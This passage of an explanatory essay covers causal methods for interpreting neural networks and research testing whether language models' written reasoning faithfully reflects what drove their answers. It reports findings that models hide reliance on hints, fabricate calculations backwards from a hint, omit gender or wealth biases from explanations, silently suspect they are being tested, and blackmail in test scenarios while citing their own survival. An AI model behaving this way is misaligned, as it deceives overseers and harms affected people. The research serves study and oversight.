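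This shows that the activations are statistically relevant to the subject's number, since P(plural | activations) differs from P(plural). It shows nothing about the verb, which isn't used to train or test the probe. The word "keys" affects both the sixth layer and the verb, but it may affect the verb by a route that bypasses whatever the probe responds to. The subject's number would then be a confounder, like the low pressure in the storm model.

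Networks carry some information that their training task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes for properties such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject did about equally well whether or not the task required the property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which probes did better than chance at predicting labels that were linguistically meaningless noise.

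### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar and colleagues propose to find out whether a network uses a property by removing it:

1. Train a probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every activation h the part that the probe responds to. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the result is h′ = h − (h · w)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
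4. Feed the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how much worse it does its job.
5. Remove the same number of directions at random, to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h · w is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The probe's weighted sum is zero for h′, as it is for every other altered activation.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The table gives the results, in per cent, for four of the six properties they tested.

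| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Kind of name, if any | 94 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy far above the roughly 59 per cent expected from guessing, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across all six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing information about the property harmed those predictions.

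The experiment supports only limited conclusions about phrase boundaries, partly because BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so it needed little grammar. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, a small loss but larger than that from random removal. They also altered only the last layer, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

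The large effects in the table are also open to doubt. Removing part of speech took 264 directions, which may have carried much other information too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could find, needed to remove only 12 directions. It reduced the probe's accuracy from 92 to 26 per cent, but word prediction fell only from 94.1 to 90.2, compared with 94.0 after random removal. When they used the original method, word prediction fell to 73.0. Most of the damage that Elazar and colleagues measured therefore probably came from removing information other than part of speech.

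The remaining loss averaged four points but was very uneven across kinds of word. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", dropped from 88 to 21 per cent, while accuracy on nouns and verbs hardly changed.

### When the information survives

A removal test can also miss information that the network uses. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer depended on how the meanings of certain words were related. The researchers removed information about this relation until a probe could do little better than chance, about 30 per cent, but the network still answered as well as before. It could hardly have done so without any information about the relation, so the removal probably missed some.

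*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains how removing only one direction, a common shortcut, can leave the information in place. Suppose an activation holds the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one works perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs y, because y is still there.

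Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe recovered the original probe's accuracy after he removed a single direction, in one case going from 0.987 to 0.988. When he removed directions until no linear probe worked, two larger pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 per cent. One network lost only 0.02 per cent of its accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction, but almost all of it when he removed the whole set.

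*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar warning about directions that seem to carry the language of a text. After these directions were removed, a retrained probe could still identify the language more than 99.7 per cent of the time. Retraining the probe takes little computation, but it tests only for linearly encoded information. Jiang leaves open how to remove a property that a network encodes nonlinearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that a network may behave the same way after a removal because another pathway preserves the behaviour.

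Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the parts of a probe's direction that matter to a model's answers. Their probe used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to track whether factual statements were true. They had instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" wrongly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, here from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top hundred features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

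Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13 per cent of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6 per cent, although this moved the probe's reading about five times as much. Removing random features changed it for 1 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures moved closer, to 12 and 8.5 per cent. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore did affect the answer, but the probe was a poor guide to which features affected it most.

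### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. We run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its sixth-layer activations at the word "keys". Then we run it on "The key to the cabinet" and insert the saved activations at "key". Suppose the probability of "are" is 0.95 in the plural run, 0.05 in the singular run, and 0.77 in the singular run with the patch. (These figures are invented.) The patch has then carried over

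(0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.8

of the difference. By repeating this for each layer and each word, researchers can map where the subject's number affects the verb.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used patching on a network that identifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced one module's output with the output it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network identified the rain as a vacuum cleaner. Patching any one of the first three such modules had this effect, so none of them is the only place where the difference between the two sounds matters.

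Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed direction to its activations, for instance to push every verb towards the plural. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining a probe with steering, because a direction can carry information about a variable without controlling what the model does.

A successful patch shows that an activation matters, but not what it stands for. The activations we took from "keys" might carry the subject's number, or they might carry the whole word. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues, tests a specific proposal:

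1. Write the proposal as a small causal model. Here a variable N is the subject's number, and the verb is plural if and only if N is plural.
2. Choose the part of the network's activations that is supposed to correspond to N, such as one direction in the sixth layer.
3. Take two sentences, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The dogs near the house". Work out what the small model implies for the first sentence if N takes its value from the second. Here the verb should be plural.
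4. Run the network on the first sentence, replace only the chosen part with its value from the second, and check whether the verb is plural.
5. Repeat this for many pairs, and count how often the network agrees with the small model.

The two sentences have different nouns, so the swap can't succeed merely by copying the word "keys". If the network always agrees with the small model, one can use the small model to correctly answer a range of what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

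### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a hierarchy of Pearl's to sort claims about the inside of a network into three kinds. Applied to the verb, it looks like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | The subject's number is decodable from layer 6 | A probe |
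| Interventional | Changing this activation changes the verb, on average, in the sentences we tested | Removal, patching or steering |
| Counterfactual | In this sentence, the verb would have been "is" if this activation had been different | A causal model that specifies what stays fixed |

Evidence for one kind of claim does not support a claim further down the table. For example, patching shows that a component is *sufficient* to change the output, but patching alone does not show that the output would not have occurred without that component, or that nothing else does the same job. Researchers often imply both when they go on to call the component "the mechanism".

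Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5 per cent used stronger language than their evidence supported. Most of these were one step too strong, such as a patching result presented as "the circuit" for a task. The figure is rough, because language models did most of the classifying and a set of seven models agreed only moderately. It also depends on treating "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, when many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works. Joshi and colleagues concede this, and find that reading such conventions more leniently lowers the figure to 47 per cent.

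They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic about single activations. We can run the same sentence through the same network twice and change one activation the second time, just as we can compare two loan forms that differ in one entry. If nothing in the network is random, this shows whether this verb depended on that activation. It is much harder to find out what the model would have written if it had treated the subject as singular, because we would first have to know which activations amount to treating it as singular.

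### Back-ups and dormant pathways

Even a well-run intervention can make a component look less important than it is. Suppose component A adds 4 points to the score for "are". Component B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 3 points when A is inactive. Removing A lowers the score by only 1 point, so A looks unimportant. B is like Billy, who throws his rock only if Suzy doesn't. As in that case, the remedy is to hold B at its actual value of 0 while we remove A, and the score then drops by the full 4 points. But we can do this only if we already know about B. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues and by McGrath and colleagues as evidence that networks have such alternative pathways.

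Interventions can also put a network into internal states it never normally enters, a problem similar to that of off-distribution inputs. Cirillo and colleagues list three common replacements for an activation: zeros, its average over a dataset, and its value in another run. A layer may never output zeros in normal use, and the average of a singular and a plural activation may not correspond to any sentence.

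Taking the replacement from another run is safer, unless we swap only part of the activation. Suppose two values in a layer's activation are (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones. Later layers ignore the first value. A positive second value would make them choose a plural verb, but it is always 0, and the network normally chooses the verb by another route. Suppose we then test the diagonal direction, along which both values rise together. The plural and singular activations differ by (1, 1) along this direction, so the swap turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The experiment succeeds even though the network doesn't normally use this direction to choose a verb. Jiang describes a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that an intervention can work through a dormant pathway in this way.

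### Several explanations that all fit

Different procedures can also produce the same outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the right order, and two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each procedure, and each of the 600 was right at least 96 per cent of the time.

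The activations did distinguish them. Sun and Toneva make harmless changes to two networks, then score the pair from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that their activations are harder to tell apart. Networks that used different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting network and a counting network scored 0.01. Examining activations can therefore reveal differences that don't appear in the outputs. But Sun and Toneva knew which procedure each network followed because they had programmed it in, and their score shows whether two networks work alike without showing how either works.

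For a trained network, nobody knows the correct interpretation in advance. Sun and Toneva point out that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary for a correct interpretation but does not guarantee one. They cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit (the part of a network responsible for a task) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

Causal abstraction makes this problem worse if we may choose any part of the activations to correspond to N. In the first layer, a network has hardly begun to combine the words, so it can't have computed which noun is the subject. But we could run the rest of the network on every possible first-layer activation, divide these activations into those that lead to a plural verb and those that don't, and define N as the group an activation belongs to. To swap N, we replace the activation with one from the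 other group. The verb then always matches the small model's prediction, because our definition of N already contains the rest of the computation. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, such as a single direction. But then they must assume that a network encodes the variables it uses in linear form, and the test will miss any that it encodes differently. As with Woodward's theory and the modified definition of an actual cause, the result depends on a choice of variables that the test doesn't determine.

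One way to limit the choice is to use the network's own neurons as the variables. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that neurons are more intelligible than most researchers believe. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret. With ordinary design improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. If this holds for networks in general, researchers won't need to search for a mapping. They will still need interventions, because a neuron can respond to plural subjects without affecting the verb.

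Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single correct set of variables. The number of features a sparse autoencoder produces depends on the researcher's settings, which many in the field regard as a defect. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where cells, organs and whole animals are all legitimate units of study. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This standard is reasonable, but two descriptions of the same level can still conflict. If one implies that a swap will change the verb and the other implies that it won't, at most one is right.

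### Judging the tools by what they are good for

Some of the largest research teams no longer have a complete account of a network's mechanisms as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends choosing tasks on current models that stand in for those problems, so that researchers can test whether a method helps.

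Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include the need to investigate unwanted behaviour in existing models and a concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

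A newer tool, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues 2026), trains one language model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

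A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain information about the activation, but it need not identify what the network uses. The method alone therefore provides the same kind of evidence as a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

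For some purposes, statistical relevance is enough. A barometer is useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a monitor that warns when a model is about to misbehave is useful even if the model does not use the feature the monitor detects. But engineers who want to stop the misbehaviour by editing the model need to know which features it uses.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the cases we care about. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which have failed when the data changed. A correlation can disappear when conditions change, and without knowing why it held, we can't tell which changes will break it. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

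## Reasons a language model gives and what changed its answer

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its activations, but they can read the reasons it gives. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought, and most will explain an answer afterwards if asked.

Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications. For one of them it writes "The income is too low for this loan", and then "Refuse". We can ask two things about this explanation:

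- Did the applicant's income make a difference to the decision?
- Did writing the sentence make a difference to the decision?

Suppose a language model refuses an applicant and writes a sentence citing the applicant's income. The income may have settled the matter before the model wrote anything, in which case the sentence is true but had no effect on the answer. Or the applicant's name may have led the model to write the sentence, which then led it to refuse. The sentence then affected the answer but leaves out the name. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Some of their tests check whether the stated reason affected the answer, and others check whether writing the explanation did.

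### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in a set of example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position but never mentioned the reordering in their explanations.

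Later researchers usually plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The third step applies the but-for test to the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. The rate at which these models acknowledged relying on a hint was often below 20 per cent, the figure Jia and Mu (2026) quote in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

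Sometimes a model's stated reasoning is misleading as well as incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with the intermediate value 0.8, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had produced 0.8 by working backwards from the hint to a value that leads to 4.

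### Changing a detail of the question

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test explanations without planting a hint. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials and cited age, skills and character. When Matton and colleagues swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and none of its explanations cited gender.

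Their general method has five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest kept.
3. The researchers put each version to the tested model 50 times and measure how far its answers shift, which gives the concept's causal effect.
4. They count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.
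5. They calculate the correlation between the effects and the mentions. A score of 1 means that they match perfectly.

| | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score is based on only 30 questions and is very uncertain. The range for the highest one runs from 0.42 to 1.00, so the table is weak evidence about which model is more faithful. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer more than any other detail, but its explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the effect.

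A fairly high score can also hide a serious omission. In one question, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two volunteers, a rich man and a poor man, was incompetent. It scored 0.72, although the men's wealth had a large effect on its answers and only 2 per cent of its explanations mentioned it.

Matton and colleagues admit that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For example, deleting the word "woman" from a description of a pregnant patient would probably change the model's answer little, because the model could infer her sex from the rest.

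### Results from 2026

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for help with matters such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's views. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as e-mails, from which the model had to infer the views. It appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

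Gema and colleagues then took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the model had to infer the views, and less often when the information came from a tool. The drop with a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Requiring a stated decision is a stricter standard than the hint test's, because mentioning the user's views isn't enough. But the evidence that the information changed the answer is weaker. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model's answer took no firm side without the information, which makes a chance match less likely but doesn't rule one out for any single answer.

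Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find its causes. One prompt asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may still have contributed, and testing this would also require putting an obscure show first.

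### Predicting an answer from the reasoning

If a model's reasoning includes "so the answer must be C", a reader can predict that the model will answer C. But reasoning can predict the answer without reporting what caused it, just as a barometer can predict storms without causing them. A harder test is whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answer to a different question. This is close to Woodward's requirement that explanations answer what-if questions.

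Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a language model to give reasoning that helps predict how its answer would change. A second model reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to a changed version of the question. The first model is rewarded for reasoning that makes the prediction correct. With planted hints, this training improved the predictions by 35 points. When the changes were more general, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, they improved by only 2 points. Success with hints is therefore weak evidence that a model will report causes that nobody planted.

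Karvonen and colleagues found that two untrained models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help other models predict the effects of edits. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Cutting the reasoning short or altering it

Researchers test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by interfering with the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On MMLU, a set of mostly factual questions, the forced answers usually matched the models' final answers even at the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Much of the reasoning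 on the easier questions therefore had little influence on the answer, although it read like deliberation.

Jia and Mu altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, in per cent:

| Questions | Right answers normally | Wrong answers after altering a step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
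| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The model seems to rely on its written steps more when the task is harder for it. Jia and Mu had altered numbers or operations in the mathematics problems and inserted misleading statements in the others, so they also swapped the two kinds of alteration. Misleading statements in school mathematics produced wrong answers 6.5 per cent of the time, while altered numbers in the harder arithmetic problems did so 64.5 per cent of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of alteration. The type still has some effect, since misleading statements led to errors only about 19 to 24 per cent of the time on the hard set's computational tasks.

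The low figure for school mathematics doesn't show that the reasoning as a whole had no effect on the answer, because the model still had its earlier steps and could write new ones after the altered step.

### Question and training as common causes

A language model produces each word from all the text before it, so a question can affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes several possible causal structures. In a causal chain, the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the question affects both, but the reasoning has no effect on the answer, just as low pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and a storm, but the reading doesn't cause the storm.

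Training can also be a common cause of a model's answer and the reason it gives. Suppose a model has learned from texts in which most nurses are women, and from others in which employers justify their choices by citing skills. It may then choose a woman for a nursing job and cite her skills, even if they had no effect on the choice.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests for these structures with two interventions. The first replaces the reasoning with random reasoning while keeping the question unchanged, and the second adds a wrong suggestion to the question while keeping the reasoning unchanged. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

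| | Addition | Multiplication | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.8 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Random reasoning | 99.4 | 4.0 | 93.2 |
| Wrong suggestion | 82.6 | 84.8 | 94.6 |
| Structure inferred | Common cause | Chain | Neither has an effect |

The same model can therefore depend on its reasoning for multiplication but hardly at all for addition. DeepSeek-R1, which developers trained by rewarding correct answers, showed a chain in five of six tasks.

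DeepSeek-R1 writes a long passage of thinking before its final steps. Replacing that passage with random text had almost no effect on its answer as long as the final steps stayed the same. This shows that the thinking has little direct effect on the answer, but it may still affect the answer by shaping those steps.

Fu and colleagues also infer that there is no effect when a change isn't statistically significant. On one set of logic problems, random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 68.6 to 63.7 per cent, and they counted this as no effect. With a larger sample, the drop might have been significant.

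### Hints that work through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the relevant cases failed it. They object to calling these explanations unfaithful. They argue that a short text can't report everything that influenced an answer, so an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false.

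To find out whether such reasoning still matters, they use mediation analysis, which *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had already applied to chains of thought. It divides the hint's influence into two parts:

- The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when we add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it.
- The indirect effect is the change when we leave out the hint but insert the reasoning the model wrote with it.

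Suppose, using invented figures, that the hinted answer normally has a probability of 0.10. If adding only the hint raises this to 0.25 and inserting only the hinted reasoning raises it to 0.50, the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.40. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three datasets, even though they had selected reasoning that didn't seem to mention the hint. But the model they used to detect mentions found only 31 per cent of them, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned the hint.

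In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by picking 40 cases by hand. They copied the first part of the reasoning the model had written with the hint into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider.

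These experiments show that reasoning can influence an answer without mentioning a hint that also influenced it. The omission is still a problem, because a reader who wants to know why the model chose C doesn't learn that it would have chosen something else without the professor's opinion.

### Joint and redundant causes

Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that work together. Karvonen and colleagues studied a piece of code that Gemma-3-27B often misdescribed. The code adds a minimum to a random number, and the model gave the wrong range for the result. How often it did so depended on the names of two parameters:

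| Names | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "max" and a neutral name | 7% |
| A neutral name and "min" | 17% |
| Two neutral names | 3% |

Compared with using neutral names, introducing only "max" raises the error rate by 4 points and introducing only "min" raises it by 14, but introducing both raises it by 84. Someone who tested each name only on its own might dismiss both.

Redundant causes are harder to find, because removing only one of them changes nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that only testing every combination is guaranteed to reveal them all, and a long prompt has too many combinations to test. So if changing one detail has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the detail played no part.

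Redundancy may also explain an apparent conflict over hints. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a reasoning step by how much it changes the probability of the final answer:

importance = P(answer | text up to and including the step) − P(answer | text before the step)

Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral questions. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the answer. With a hint, only 15 per cent did. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning written with a hint did change the answer. The results may differ because Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could produce the answer whatever the model wrote, while Macar and colleagues removed it. However, the models and questions also differed.

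A step can be logically necessary and still have zero importance by this measure. If a model always works out one part of a logic problem correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the probability of the right answer, even though a mistake there would have led to a wrong one. Du and colleagues accept this result because they want to know what a step adds to what the model would have done anyway.

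Macar and colleagues found that when they deleted an idea from a model's reasoning, the model often restated it later in other words, so they regenerated the text until the idea no longer appeared. They applied this method to scenarios in which a model blackmails someone and its reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences hardly changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, whereas removing plans had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are mostly rationalisations. But a sentence can describe a real cause even if removing it changes little. To learn whether the threat to the model's survival mattered, we would have to remove the threat from the scenario.

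### Giving a reason and describing a cause

People also give reasons to justify a decision. "The income is too low for this loan" may be a good reason to refuse even if something else caused the refusal. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people often need reasons from an AI system. They argue that someone who acts on a system's advice can properly be responsible for the decision only if an explanation of the advice is available, and they think reasons are especially suitable as explanations here.

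Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that tools for explaining opaque models don't reveal the models' reasons. He considers two views of reason explanations. On the first view, a reason explanation cites the states that moved someone to act, and these must involve taking something to count in favour of the act. Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's states could do this. On the second view, it shows how the decision looked good from the decision-maker's own point of view, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that opaque models lack these. He recommends treating the tools' outputs as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, because talk of reasons may lead people to rely on the models too much.

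The argument is persuasive for a feature attribution, which is only a list of numbers. It is less clear how far the argument extends to language models, which can at least answer questions about why a decision was right. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's standard that giving a reason means taking on commitments. A speaker whose commitments conflict has to repair or withdraw what she said. Muhammad asks whether a short answer from Claude Sonnet meets this standard or only resembles an answer that does.

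Some researchers reply that human decisions are opaque too, so if we accept simplified reasons from people, we should accept them from machines. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison. The word "regulative" suggests one important difference. A loan officer who says she refused an application because of the income gives others grounds to expect her to treat the next applicant with that income the same way, and they can hold her to it. We can't assume a language model's stated reason will apply to its next decision, but we can check by giving it the same application under a different name.
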